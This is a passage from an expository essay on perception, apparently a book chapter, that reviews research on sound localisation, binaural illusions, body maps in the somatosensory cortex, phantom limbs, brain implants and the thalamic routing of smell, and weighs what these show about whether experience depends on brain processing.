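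Comparing the sound at the two ears is not enough to determine its direction. A source 30° to the right of straight ahead and one 30° to the right of straight behind produce nearly the same differences in time and level between the ears, as do various sources above and below. The folds of the outer ear help distinguish these directions by strengthening some frequencies and weakening others in a pattern that depends on where the sound comes from. Carlile describes one listener for whom a sound from the front had a peak near 4,000 Hz and a sharp dip at 8,000 Hz, while a sound from behind had a peak at around 8,000 Hz with dips on either side. These patterns differ from person to person, and people often locate sounds poorly when they listen through a simulation of someone else's ears.

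Listeners hear one voice coming from a particular place. They don't hear the cues themselves, such as a lag of 300 microseconds or a dip at 8,000 Hz.

### How the brainstem compares the ears

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could represent differences in a sound's arrival time at the two ears as positions in the brain. As Carr and MacLeod describe it, each neuron in a row receives a nerve fibre from each ear and responds most strongly when impulses from both arrive together. The fibres differ in length, so impulses take longer to reach some neurons than others. If a sound reaches the left ear 200 microseconds before the right, the impulses coincide only at the neuron whose fibre from the left ear delays them by 200 microseconds more than its fibre from the right. At 7 metres per second, roughly the speed that Carr and MacLeod estimate for gerbils, that delay requires 1.4 millimetres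 of extra fibre. The position of the most active neuron indicates the sound's direction, so the row is a map of direction, which the inner ear lacks.

Encke and Dietz (2022), in *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans*, note that the delay lines Jeffress predicted exist in the barn owl's nucleus laminaris, part of the brainstem. Further along the pathway, the owl's midbrain contains a map of the space around the bird. Nobody has found such delay lines in a mammal, although the medial superior olive, part of the mammalian brainstem, does contain neurons that detect coincidences.

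Carr and MacLeod credit a 2001 paper by David McAlpine and two colleagues with making researchers reconsider whether Jeffress's circuit applies to mammals. In small mammals, many of these neurons respond most to time differences larger than the animal's head can produce. Encke and Dietz report that the preferred difference is typically about one-eighth of a cycle of the sound. At 500 Hz that is 250 microseconds, but a gerbil's head produces at most about 150. Such neurons would make a poor map of sound direction, but their firing rates change steeply as a sound crosses the midline. The rival account therefore proposes that each side of the brain has a broadly tuned population that responds more to sounds from the opposite side, and that the balance between the two populations indicates the direction. Grothe and Pecka (2014), in *The natural history of sound localization in mammals*, argue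 that birds and mammals separately evolved the ability to locate sounds, so there is no particular reason to expect the owl's solution in people.

Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019), in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*, tested the two accounts on human listeners. Suppose that a sound on the right makes the left population fire 90 times a second and the right population 30 times, a difference of 60. If a much quieter sound from the same place produces rates of 30 and 10, the difference is 20. If the brain judges direction by this difference, the quiet sound should seem nearer the middle. In Jeffress's circuit, the same neuron is most active for both sounds, so they should seem to come from the same direction on average.

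Ten people judged the position of low-frequency noise that reached one ear up to 375 microseconds before the other. Softer noise seemed nearer to the middle, even when the researchers adjusted the noise to make all its frequencies about equally audible. The result is also evidence against the idea that the brain takes the ratio of the two rates, because in the example the ratio is 3:1 for both sounds.

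Recordings from human brains mostly agree with the balance account, but less directly. In *The neural representation of an auditory spatial cue in the primate cortex*, Undurraga, Luke and colleagues (2024) measured the magnetic and electrical activity of the cortex while people heard sounds with longer and longer time differences between the ears. The activity rose and fell in a regular pattern, and listeners' ratings of the sounds followed it. Model neurons reproduced this pattern well when their preferred time differences stayed within the narrow range found in other mammals. *Processing of frequency and location in human subcortical auditory structures* reports scans of deeper structures that also favoured the balance account, but the scanner's resolution was coarse, and differences in sound level could have produced the result. Perhaps neither account holds everywhere. Carr and MacLeod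 think a Jeffress-like map becomes efficient for higher frequencies in animals with large heads.

Some human results fit neither account. The 2026 study *Localization of Free-Field Sound Sources* tested how well people who had had a mild stroke could locate low-frequency noise played over headphones and from loudspeakers. Two of them heard the headphone noise much too far to the right, but not the loudspeaker noise. Another located the headphone noise normally but the loudspeaker noise badly. Standard models can't explain this, because they convert a given time difference between the ears into a direction in much the same way for headphones and loudspeakers.

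The inside-view account does not depend on which theory is right, since both describe a computation. But if the balance account is right, hearing is a good example of the difference between vehicle and content, because people hear voices spread out around them even though nothing in this part of the brain needs to be spread out in the same way.

### Hearing what neither ear receives

Researchers can use headphones to send each ear its own signal, and some combinations produce experiences that neither signal could produce alone. One is the *binaural beat*, which, according to *Beating stress*, a German scientist named Dove discovered in the nineteenth century. If a single loudspeaker plays tones of 400 and 404 Hz, the waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, and the sound swells and fades four times a second, which a microphone would register. If the 400 Hz tone goes only to the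 left ear and the 404 Hz tone only to the right, each ear receives a steady tone, but people still hear four beats a second. The tones never overlap in the air, as *Effects of self-administered binaural beats on meditative and introspective states* points out, so the beat must arise in processing after the ears.

The beat is probably a by-product of the system for hearing direction. The 404 Hz tone gains four cycles a second on the 400 Hz tone, so the lag between the ears runs through a whole cycle every quarter of a second. When the tones are close enough in frequency for the lag to change slowly, people hear one tone that seems to move between the ears, according to *Long Term Use of Personalised Binaural Beats in the Alpha Range*. We would expect this if the brain treated the lag as a direction. The beats also become hard to hear when the tones rise above 1,000 to 1,500 Hz, which is about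 where timing becomes much less useful for locating sounds. *Analysis of the effect of 6‐Hz binaural beats* names the medial superior olive, where the signals from the two ears meet, as a likely source.

*Huggins pitch*, which Cramer and Huggins described in 1958, is more striking. The listener hears the same hissing noise in both ears, except that in one ear a narrow band of frequencies is shifted by half a cycle, so that its peaks fall where the other ear has troughs. In *Central Auditory Masking by an Illusory Tone*, the band ran from 475 to 525 Hz. People hear a faint tone at about 500 Hz within this noise. The tone is about as noticeable as the one they would hear if the band were 7 decibels stronger (five times the power) in both ears.

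Neither ear alone receives any cue to this pitch, as *An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* explains. The noise in the band is random to begin with, and turning it upside down leaves it just as random. Over loudspeakers the tone is weak or absent, because the signals mix before they reach the ears. (This makes it a good way to check that people taking part in an online experiment are really wearing headphones.)

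The tone could come from the difference between the signals at the two ears. If the narrow band is b and the rest of the noise is n, one ear receives n + b and the other n − b. Subtracting the second signal from the first removes n and leaves 2b, a narrow band of noise around 500 Hz that would sound like a rough tone on its own. The brain may not literally subtract, but any process that finds where the two signals differ would pick out the same band.

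It isn't clear whether this tone involves the same part of the cortex as an ordinary one. *The harmonic organization of auditory cortex* describes two brain-imaging studies that disagree. One found no significant response to Huggins pitch at the outer end of a fold called Heschl's gyrus, an area thought to process pitch, but the other found a response there on both sides of the brain.

Headphones can also make a listener hear a sound where there is no source. According to *Noises on*, when two unrelated and very short bursts of noise are played, one to each ear, the listener hears one compact sound at a definite point inside the head. Its position depends on the chance differences in time and level between the two bursts. With longer bursts, the listener hears a broad, vague noise instead.

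### Learning to hear with altered ears

Headphone illusions last only as long as the unusual signals do. In *Relearning sound localization with new ears*, Hofman and colleagues (1998) altered the signals for weeks by putting small moulds into the outer ears of four people. The moulds changed the pattern of peaks and dips that indicates a sound's height. According to Discover's *What's a Pinna For?*, the wearers were members of the team and a student. They looked towards each sound in a dark laboratory while the researchers recorded where their eyes pointed.

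At first the wearers could not judge height. John van Opstal, one of the researchers, told Discover that sounds from many different positions seemed to move only from side to side. Carlile reports that the wearers kept the moulds in for between 19 and 39 days and became much better at judging height. Three of them came close to their original accuracy, and the fourth fell somewhat short. When they took the moulds out, they immediately located sounds as well as before. They had learned a new set of cues without losing the old one, which Hofman compared in The Independent to "the acquisition of a new language".

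The wearers noticed nothing wrong outside the laboratory, even on the first day. Van Opstal's explanation is that they could usually see what was making a sound, and vision both overrode their hearing and retrained it. But vision can't be the only thing that retrains hearing. Carlile notes that people with moulds also get better at locating sounds from places they cannot see, and that they learn faster and better when their own movements give them feedback.

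The sample was small, with only four people, most of whom knew the purpose of the experiment. Eye movements also can't show how the sounds seemed to the wearers. A wearer might have learned to look up on hearing a certain quality of hiss, even if the hiss never seemed to come from above. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but people who noticed no change in their hearing don't seem to have been working out directions by rule.

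There are limits to what people can relearn. Bremen and colleagues made moulds that differed between the ears, so that a sound's height affected the difference in sound level between the two ears, as it does in barn owls. Eleven people, including three who co-wrote the paper, wore the moulds for between 3 and 59 days. The experiments took place in 2008 and 2010, but the results came out only in September 2026. The researchers measured how closely the listeners' responses followed the real height, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. For noise with a full range of frequencies, the average fell from 0.94 to about 0.1 when the moulds went in, and later recovered by only 0.24. Even this overstates the recovery, because it uses each listener's best session. The moulds also made a sound's height pull its apparent direction slightly to one side, because the brain went on treating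 the new level differences as cues to horizontal direction. This error did not go away with practice.

### Whether the computation detects something real

These experiments are strong evidence that the brain computes the space people hear, and at least some of the pitches. They are much weaker evidence that people hear only an inner model, because computing something can be a way of detecting it. A radar set computes a ship's actual distance from the delay of an echo. A naive realist can similarly say that the friend really is to the left, and that the brain makes this fact available by comparing the signals from the two ears.

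The ear-mould experiment fits this reply surprisingly well. With the moulds in, the same sound at the eardrum led to different judgements of height on the first day and a month later, although the inner ear had not changed. If the judgements reflect what the wearers heard, processing after the receptors altered their experience and made it more accurate. A defender of selection can say that the wearers could not detect height on the first day and had learned to by the end. The agreement on unique yellow among people with very different cone ratios is a similar case.

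When softer sounds seem nearer the middle, the heard direction changes while the time difference between the ears stays the same, which is harder to describe as detection. Someone who rejects internal dependence would have to call this an illusion, which is reasonable, since the sound seems to be somewhere it is not.

For binaural beats, the reply has to appeal to a relation between the two signals. That relation is real, since the lag between the tones goes through its cycle four times a second and people hear a rhythm at that rate. But they hear it as a change in the strength of the sound, though the strength of each tone stays constant. When the difference in frequency is very small, they hear movement, though nothing is moving.

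The same reply explains much about Huggins pitch. Encke and Dietz describe experiments in which people listen for a quiet 500 Hz tone in noise that is identical in both ears. If the tone's waveform is inverted in one ear, people can detect it at a level 15 decibels lower, or about a thirtieth of the power. Listening with one ear brings no such benefit. In everyday life, a band of frequencies in which the signals at the two ears differ is a good sign that a sound is coming from a different place than the background noise. A system that picks out such bands is useful, and the Huggins stimulus contains such a band without the extra source. So the listener is responding to a real feature of the two signals, and this feature explains why the pitch is near 500 Hz.

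However, listeners hear a tone, not a mismatch between two signals, and there is no tone in either ear or anywhere in the room. They can also hear a similar pitch when the signals in the two ears match exactly and one band of the noise is stronger. A naive realist could say that the two stimuli share a property, because the band around 500 Hz stands out in some way in both, much as metamers share the power to excite the cones equally. That would explain why the two experiences are similar, but it would not make the tone real. The simplest description is that the listener's experience represents a tone that isn't there. As with olo, naive realists can set this aside as an illusion, but they still have to explain why it is so much like hearing a real tone.

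## Maps of the body in the brain and the body as it is felt

The skin, unlike the inner ear, has a spatial layout that the brain can copy. Neighbouring patches of skin mostly send their signals to neighbouring parts of the somatosensory cortex, a strip just behind the central sulcus, the deep groove that runs down each side of the brain. The legs are mapped near the top of the strip, the hand lower down, and the face and tongue below the hand. This map has very odd proportions, so experiments can test whether it is the model of the body that people experience. If it is, the felt body should have the same proportions.

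### How Penfield and Boldrey made the map

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Edwin Boldrey published the map in 1937. Their data came from 126 patients whom Penfield operated on between 1928 and 1936, according to *A little man of some importance* (Catani, 2017). The brain itself does not feel pain, so the patients needed only a local anaesthetic and stayed awake while Penfield touched the exposed cortex with an electrode carrying a weak current. Unlike animals, they could tell him what they felt and in which part of the body.

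Boldrey went through Penfield's notes, photographs and drawings, and sketched 170 maps of the points that had produced a feeling or movement in each part of the body. The two men summarized these maps in a drawing of a distorted person with long fingers, a large mouth and a huge tongue. This was the first sensory homunculus, although it also covered movement.

The fingertips and lips take up so much cortex because they have so many nerve fibres for their size. They also have much finer touch. On a fingertip, people can tell two points from one when the points are only a few millimetres apart, but on the back the points have to be several centimetres apart. As a simplified example, suppose each small region of cortex responds to one patch of skin, 2 mm wide on the fingertips and 20 mm wide on the back. A 2 cm square of skin then contains 10 × 10 = 100 patches on the fingertips and only one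 on the back, so the fingertips need a hundred times as much cortex for the same area of skin. Neuroscientists call the amount of cortex for a given area of skin its *cortical magnification*.

The general order of the map has held up well, but many of the details have not. Penfield and Boldrey meant the size of each body part in their drawing to show the length of its region along the central sulcus, but textbooks later took it to show area. When Catani redrew the figure by area, the arm became much larger and closer in size to the hand. The original drawing also exaggerated the length of the tongue's region, an error Penfield corrected in a later version.

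The figure also leaves out a good deal of overlap. In the original data, the regions for the mouth, arm and hand partly coincide, and many patients felt a touch when Penfield stimulated the strip in front of the groove, which mainly controls movement. In a single patient, stimulating two points that are far apart can produce a feeling in the same part of the body, while stimulating a point between them produces a feeling in another part. Penfield warned readers not to make too much of the figure's shape and proportions.

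Later measurements generally support the order of body parts along the strip, according to *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex*, but researchers have only recently begun to measure the hand and face areas in two dimensions. Surgeons still stimulate the cortex of awake patients. *Males but not females report genital sensations evoked by fixed-parameter stimulation* describes tumour operations in which researchers applied currents of 6–8 milliamps and only the men reported feelings in the genitals. The same settings might have failed to produce a feeling in women even if their brains have a map of the genitals, so with this method the absence of a report is much weaker evidence than a report.

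### Touch without the skin

Romo and colleagues showed in 1998 that electrical pulses in a monkey's somatosensory cortex could replace a vibration on the skin if the two had the same frequency. But a monkey can't describe what the pulses feel like. *Neuroprosthetics* traces how this work led to implants in paralysed people, by Robert Gaunt's group in 2016 and Richard Andersen's in 2018. In the 2016 study, by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues, a man with a spinal cord injury felt touches in his own hand when the researchers stimulated his cortex. Where he felt them depended on the electrode's position, roughly as expected from the brain's map of the body. De Lafuente (2018) reports in *Regaining the senses of touch and movement* that Andersen's patient felt both pressure on the skin and movements of the arm.

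The effect can last for years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes five people who had such implants for between 2 and 10 years and together received more than 170 million pulses in 623 hours of stimulation. The current they needed to feel anything rose by about 3.7 microamps a year on average, but the person with the oldest implant could still feel touches after ten years. On 53 occasions, or about once in 23,000 trials, a feeling continued after the current had stopped. It usually lasted less than ten seconds, but one person kept feeling something for about nine and a half minutes, with neither an object on the skin nor a current in the brain to produce it.

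These feelings can be fairly specific. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, a 2025 study, three paralysed men adjusted the stimulation to create a suitable feeling for each of several virtual objects, without knowing which settings they were changing. Afterwards they could match the sensations to the objects more often than chance, even without visual cues. The more alike two objects would feel, the more often the men confused them. This is good evidence that the stimulation itself carried information about the objects, although the researchers think that seeing the objects also contributed to the experience.

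The people in these experiments had all felt ordinary touch for years before their injuries, and some still do in part of the hand. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* describes two men who have no feeling on the little-finger side of the hand but still have some on the thumb side. The results therefore don't show that the same stimulation would feel like a touch on the hand to someone born without a hand.

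### The distance between two touches

If people experienced the map itself, a coin should feel many times wider on a fingertip than on the back. The physiologist Ernst Weber found a much weaker effect of this kind in 1834. When he moved the two points of a compass across his skin, they seemed further apart on sensitive areas such as the palm than on less sensitive ones such as the forearm. Later experiments have confirmed this effect, now called Weber's illusion.

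Longo (2016) reports in *Distorted body representations in healthy cognition* that Taylor-Clarke, Jacobsen and Haggard estimated in 2004 that the illusion is only about 10% as strong as cortical magnification would predict. Longo thinks even this may be too high. In owl monkeys, cortical magnification differs by up to a factor of a hundred between areas of skin, and he doubts that any human illusion reaches more than 1–2% of that. This comparison is slightly unfair, because magnification concerns areas and the illusion concerns distances, and a hundredfold difference in area corresponds to a tenfold difference in distance. But a tenfold illusion would still be enormous, since two points 1 cm apart on the most sensitive skin would feel as far apart as two points 10 cm apart on the least sensitive.

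The brain therefore seems to correct for most of the map's distortion. Psychologists call this *tactile size constancy*, by analogy with vision, where a friend who walks away does not seem to shrink even though the image in the eye gets smaller. The correction seems to use information about the body's size. Taylor-Clarke and colleagues showed people magnified or reduced views of their own body parts, and this changed how far apart touches on those parts felt afterwards. Longo also describes an experiment by de Vignemont, Ehrsson and Haggard that used vibration to make a finger feel longer than it was. Two touches on that finger then felt further apart. The skin and the distance between the touches had not changed, so these effects must arise in later processing.

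Some distortion remains after the correction. Longo and Haggard (2011), in *Weber's Illusion and Body Shape*, touched 20 blindfolded people on the back of the hand with pairs of points, once across the hand and once along it, and asked which pair felt further apart. On average, two points about 3 cm apart across the hand felt as far apart as two points 4 cm apart along it. All 20 people showed this bias. In further experiments, the bias also appeared when people turned the hand sideways, so it depends on direction relative to the hand, not to the eyes or trunk. There was no such bias on the palm.

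A likely cause is the shape of the *receptive fields*, the patches of skin that single cells in the touch system respond to. On the hairy skin of the limbs, these patches are oval and longer along the limb than across it. Longo and Haggard suggest that the brain judges distance roughly by counting the receptive fields between two touches, as though all of them were round and the same size. Suppose each field is 5 mm wide and 10 mm long. A distance of 3 cm then spans six fields across the hand but only three along it, so it should feel twice as long across. Some animal studies suggest that real fields are more than twice as long as they are wide, but people overestimate distances across the hand by only 30–40%. Simple counting would therefore exaggerate this distortion too.

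Longo and Haggard consider two explanations of the correction. The brain might first represent a touch with all the distortions of the map, and then rescale it with an accurate model of the body, but not quite enough. Or it might represent the touch only once, with a slightly distorted body model. They prefer the second explanation because it is simpler and because nobody has found evidence of two separate representations of the size of one touch. If they are right, people may never have an experience with the map's proportions.

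The correction works better for whole objects. Tamè, Limbu and colleagues (2022), in *Size Constancy Mechanisms*, compared how people feel the size of solid plastic shapes and the distance between pairs of points on the back of the hand. When the shapes were curved to fit the hand, one lying across it had to be only about 6% shorter than one lying along it for the two to feel the same size. For pairs of points, the distance across had to be about 15% shorter. In an earlier version with flat shapes, the bias was reversed, probably because a flat edge doesn't fully touch the curved back of a hand.

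In *Tactile adaptation transfers between distance and continuous size* (Tamè, Khan and colleagues, 2026), blindfolded people repeatedly felt widely spaced points on one hand and closely spaced points on the other. Afterwards, pairs of points felt closer together and solid objects felt smaller on the hand that had felt the wide spacing. Repeated touches with solid objects mainly changed how big other solid objects felt. The researchers conclude that the brain works out the distance between two touches at an early stage and the size of an object at a later one.

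The 2022 paper by Tamè and colleagues cites evidence that activity in the somatosensory cortex closely follows how large a touch feels. This suggests that a higher area may not be needed to correct the distorted map. The cells could keep their places on the map while their activity reflects a corrected estimate. So the evidence counts against the idea that people experience the layout of this area, but not against the idea that its activity helps to determine what they experience.

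### Where the hand seems to be

People know roughly where their hands are with their eyes closed, and this *position sense* needs a model of the body as well. Receptors in the muscles, joints and skin indicate how far each joint is bent, but no receptor indicates how long the arm is. Suppose the upper arm has length u and points at an angle α from straight ahead, and the elbow turns the forearm, of length f, through a further angle β. If the arm lies flat at shoulder height, the wrist is

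u cos α + f cos(α + β)

in front of the shoulder. The receptors supply α and β, but u and f have to come from memory. If α and β are both zero and the brain stores 20 cm for a forearm that is really 25 cm long, the wrist will seem 5 cm closer than it is.

Longo and Haggard (2010), in *An implicit body representation underlying human position sense*, measured this stored model for the hand. Eighteen people put their left hand under a board and pointed with a stick to where they thought each knuckle and fingertip was. The researchers analysed only the distances between these points, so errors in locating the whole hand did not affect the results. On average, the fingers mapped this way were 28% too short and the gaps between the knuckles were 67% too wide. The results were similar when people turned the hand sideways or pointed to the right hand instead.

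Longo and Haggard see traces of the sensory homunculus in this squat hand. The underestimate of finger length grows from the thumb to the little finger, much as the amount of cortex for each finger shrinks, and the overestimate of width fits the oval shape of the receptive fields. But the resemblance is only partial, because the homunculus has long fingers. A position sense that simply copied it would make people overestimate the length of their fingers, and they underestimate it.

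Later work makes a direct link with the map less likely. Longo, Mattioni and Ganea (2015), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Distortions of Implicit Hand Maps*, asked people to mark their knuckles on the outline of a hand, and found that many were wrong about where their knuckles are. This mistake explains part of the shortening of the fingers, but not the extra width. Longo and Morcom (2016), in *No Correlation between Distorted Body Representations*, measured the distortions in touch and in position sense in the same people. Each was consistent within a person, but people with a large distortion in one did not tend to have a large distortion in the other. The brain therefore probably doesn't use a single distorted model of the hand for both.

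People also don't believe that their hands have this shape. When Longo and Haggard asked the same people to pick the picture most like their own hand, their choices were about right. It's unclear which of these results, if any, shows how the hand feels. People might point using information that never enters experience, and they might choose a picture using memories of seeing their hand. But none of these results suggests that the body feels as if it has the proportions of the homunculus.

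### Phantom hands

Most people who lose an arm or leg continue to feel it. Longo mentions patients whose missing leg feels so real that they try to walk on it. These phantom limbs are a clear case of a mistaken body representation, since the person feels a limb that isn't there.

For decades, most researchers thought that the map reorganises after an amputation. When monkeys lost the signals from a hand or arm, the part of the cortex that had responded to it began to respond to body parts next to it on the map, such as the face. Brain imaging seemed to show the same in people. In 1995 Herta Flor and colleagues reported that amputees had more phantom pain the further the response to the lips had shifted towards the area of the missing hand. If so, the layout of the map would matter a great deal for what people feel.

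The neuroscientist Tamar Makin and her colleagues have argued that the brain's map of the hand mostly survives amputation. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, including Makin, 2016) used a high-resolution scanner and found separate areas for the missing fingers even decades after the hand was lost. But the study could only compare amputees with other people, so it couldn't show whether each person's map was the same as before the amputation.

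Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned the same people before and after they lost an arm. Over seven years they found 18 possible participants, but because of medical and other problems only three completed the study. Each had two scans before the operation and two in the six months after it. One had another scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. Participants tapped each finger in turn in the scanner, or tried to once the hand was gone, and pursed their lips. When they tried to move the missing hand, the muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted, and the brain responded differently than when they only imagined moving it, so the attempts were not merely imagined movement.

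The maps hardly changed. For every finger, the pattern of activity six months after the operation was strongly correlated with the pattern before it (correlations of 0.68 to 0.91). The researchers also used the scans from before the amputation to train a computer program to tell the fingers apart, then tested it on scans of the phantom fingers. In the final scans, it was right about 90% of the time for two of the participants and 67% for the third, who had the longest gap between scans and had trouble moving the fingers before the operation. All three results were well above chance. The area for the lips did not spread into the area for the hand, nor had it in 26 other people who had lost a hand or arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

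Schone and colleagues think earlier researchers were misled by their mapping method. Those researchers stimulated the remaining body parts and assigned each piece of cortex to whichever part excited it most. This method leaves out the missing hand, so it can assign the hand's area to the lips even when they excite it only weakly. People born without a hand may be different. *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* found that in these people the response to the lips had moved into the hand area. It found no clear shift in amputees, although some of the tests on amputees were inconclusive.

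Three people are a small sample, but their results are hard to reconcile with a large reorganisation in every amputee, and they undermine the large shift of the lips in the map that Flor's explanation requires. Small changes are easier to reconcile with the results, and some of the tests did find that the patterns for different fingers had become slightly less distinct. Showing whether phantom pain depends on changes in the map would take many more patients.

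Schone and colleagues conclude that the somatosensory cortex supports a resilient "model" of the body. This fits the inside-view account well, since both the felt hand and its map outlast the real hand. However, the activity appeared when people tried to move, so signals from elsewhere in the brain may have produced it. The finding therefore doesn't show that the map alone keeps the phantom in experience.

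### Maps in vision and smell

The best evidence that the size of a map affects experience comes from vision. The primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, contains a map of the visual field. The size of this area varies a good deal from person to person. In 2011 Schwarzkopf, Song and Rees found that people with a smaller primary visual cortex tend to experience stronger size illusions. One was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when surrounded by large circles than by small ones.

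One possible explanation is that cells influence their neighbours over a fixed distance on the cortex. If this distance were 6 mm, the influence would reach 2 degrees of the visual field in a person with 3 mm of cortex per degree, and 3 degrees in a person with 2 mm per degree. The surrounding circles would then have more effect on the person with the smaller map. The finding is only a correlation between people. If this explanation is right, though, the layout of a map can affect experience without itself being experienced, since a larger visual cortex does not make the world look larger.

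In *Wider than the Sky*, Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich argue that neuroscientists have relied far too much on maps. They ask who is supposed to read a map in the brain, since no one wants to revive the idea of a little observer inside the head. Their main example is smell, which has no simple order like the frequency of sounds or the location of touches on the skin. Odour molecules differ in thousands of chemical properties, and one type of receptor can respond to different properties in different molecules.

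Barwich and colleagues point out that the arrangement of cell clusters in the olfactory bulb, where signals from the nose first arrive, is flexible and depends partly on experience. The bulb is therefore less like a map of odours than it once seemed. The main cortical area for smell has even less order, as Barwich (2018) explains in *The Cinderella of the Senses*. Neither chemically similar substances nor similar smells, such as rose and lavender, have neighbouring places there. The cells that respond to a particular odour can also change over time, which neuroscientists call *representational drift*.

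This is a strong objection to the idea that the brain represents things by laying them out in space, but a weaker one to representation in general. People can smell the difference between a rose and a lemon without any such layout, just as they can hear where a voice is without a map of directions in the inner ear. But a pattern of activity scattered over the cortex could still stand for the smell of roses, and Craik's idea of a model required only that its parts be related in the right way, not that they be arranged like the things they represent. The maps in touch and vision could exist for a practical reason, such as keeping the connections between cells short.

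### Why activity in one place feels like a touch on the thumb

The implants are the most direct evidence so far that processing beyond the sense organs is enough for an experience. Olo and Huggins pitch both required unusual signals in the eye or ear, but a paralysed man can feel pressure on a finger without any signal from the skin. Naive realists can call this an illusion too, but they face the same difficulty as in those cases.

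This doesn't mean activity in the somatosensory cortex is enough by itself. As Catani notes, stimulating one part of the brain also activates connected areas, and the patients were awake, with the rest of the brain working. Thompson, who thinks the whole animal perceives and not just its brain, could accept all the implant results. These results also don't establish internal dependence, because the implants replace normal detection instead of changing how the brain handles a touch it has detected.

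The experiments also leave open why activity at a particular point on the cortex feels like a touch on the thumb and not on the lip. The point's location can't be the whole answer. Suppose a surgeon could swap the thumb cells with the lip cells and stretch their connections so that each cell still exchanged the same signals with the same partners at the same times. A scan would show a scrambled map, but there is no obvious reason why the person would feel anything different. Researchers can use the map to predict where a patient will feel something, but the patient's brain doesn't need to use it to locate the feeling.

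A more promising answer is that the activity represents the thumb because touching the thumb normally causes it, or because the brain uses it to control the thumb. Phantom hands rule out the simplest version of this answer. An amputated thumb can no longer cause activity in the brain, yet a very similar pattern of activity occurs when the person tries to move it, and the person still feels a thumb. If causes determine what the activity represents, they must include causes from before the amputation.

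## Routes through the thalamus, and experiments that reroute the senses

The question of why activity in one place in the brain feels like a touch on the thumb also applies to differences between the senses. Activity at the back of the brain usually comes with seeing and activity at the sides with hearing, although the cortex in both places has a similar basic structure. One possible answer is that each sense feels as it does because of the route its signals take through the brain. Smell is a good test of this idea because its signals take an unusual route. Researchers have also rerouted visual signals in newborn animals.

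### From the sense organs to the cortex

The cell groups that make up the thalamus are called nuclei. The table lists the ones that relay signals for vision, hearing and touch.

| Sense | Stage before the thalamus or cortex | Relay in the thalamus | First area of cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Retina | Lateral geniculate nucleus | Primary visual cortex |
| Hearing | Inferior colliculus, in the midbrain | Medial geniculate nucleus | Primary auditory cortex |
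| Touch | Brainstem | Ventral posterior nucleus | Somatosensory cortex |
| Smell | Olfactory bulb | None | Olfactory cortex |

Signals about smell do reach the thalamus, but only after they reach the olfactory cortex. *Stinking Consciousness!* (Young, 2012) describes two routes from the olfactory cortex to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. One is direct, and the other passes through the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus.

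A *first-order relay* gets its main input from a sense organ, often by way of other cell groups, and passes it to the cortex. A *higher-order relay* gets its main input from one area of the cortex and passes it to another. The three nuclei in the table are first-order relays, and the mediodorsal nucleus is a higher-order one. Signals about a strawberry's colour therefore go through the thalamus before they reach the cortex, while signals about its smell reach the olfactory cortex before the thalamus. The cortex also sends many fibres back to the thalamus, forming loops that are central to several theories of consciousness.

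### The argument from smell

Smell also feels unlike the other senses. The strawberry has a visible outline and the friend's voice has a direction, but the smell of strawberries seems to have no shape and hardly any location. Smells are closely tied to memory and emotion too, and a whiff can bring back a childhood kitchen or make someone feel sick. The routing argument is that smell feels different because the brain is wired to handle it differently. If so, experience reflects how the brain constructs it as well as what is in the world. According to *Smelling phenomenal* (2014), Stevenson argued in 2009 that smell's unusual wiring makes the experience of it different from that of the other senses.

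Smell's lack of spatial layout has a simpler explanation. Light travels in straight lines, so the eye can form an image, but odour molecules drift on air currents and mix before they reach the nose. A relay in the thalamus could not restore information that the nose never picked up. Hearing supports this explanation, since people hear where sounds come from even though the cochlea has no map of space. Spatial layout seems to depend on whether the sensory signals contain spatial information that the brain can extract.

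The emotional side of smell is harder to explain in this way. The olfactory bulb also sends fibres directly to the amygdala, which is important for emotion, and this may help to explain why smells are so often delightful or disgusting. But that explanation depends on the extra connection, not on the missing relay in the thalamus. Smell also detects smoke and rotten food, so sorting odours into pleasant and unpleasant would be useful whatever route the signals took. *Smelling phenomenal* cites evidence that people from different cultures agree more about which odours are pleasant than about how to classify them. This doesn't settle whether the wiring is responsible, because people everywhere have the same kind of nose as well as the same wiring.

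Taste is another problem for the argument. Young writes that smell is the only sense that doesn't need a thalamic relay between its receptors and the cortex, so taste must need one. Yet sweetness has about as little shape as the smell of strawberries and is at least as closely tied to pleasure.

Smell is the only sense that skips the relay in the thalamus, so comparing the senses cannot separate the effect of the route from the effects of smell's other peculiarities, including the chemistry of odours. Separating them would take an experiment that changes the route and leaves the sense organ unchanged.

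### Theories that require the thalamus

Even if the missing relay doesn't explain what smells are like, it may be a problem for theories on which nothing is conscious without the thalamus. Young's targets include a theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who worked mainly on vision and treated the thalamus as necessary for awareness. He also criticises global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems such as memory and speech, and integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how a system unifies information. The versions of both that he discusses give the thalamus an essential role. Young argues that smell shows all these theories to be either false or incomplete. (Crick had acknowledged in 1984 that his claims about thalamic connections did not apply to smell, but assumed that the theory would still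 generalise.)

Young's main evidence comes from damage to the mediodorsal nucleus. Rats with this damage can still detect odours and tell them apart, although they have trouble when researchers swap which odour earns a reward. A rat might detect an odour without experiencing it, so the human cases matter more, but there are few of them and their results are not entirely consistent. He describes a 2009 study by Sela and colleagues in which patients could detect odours and judge their strength but could not identify them, even from a list. In a 2011 study by Tham and colleagues, patients with damage on the left side could still name odours but were worse at telling them apart than at a similar task in vision. Two other patients, with damage on both sides, perceived the character of odours abnormally.

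This is fairly good evidence that people can smell things with a damaged mediodorsal nucleus, but much weaker evidence that they could do so without a thalamus, because the patients still had the rest of theirs. Young sets aside the parts of the thalamus that keep people awake, arguing that being awake is different from being aware of something. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves open whether other nuclei contribute to awareness.

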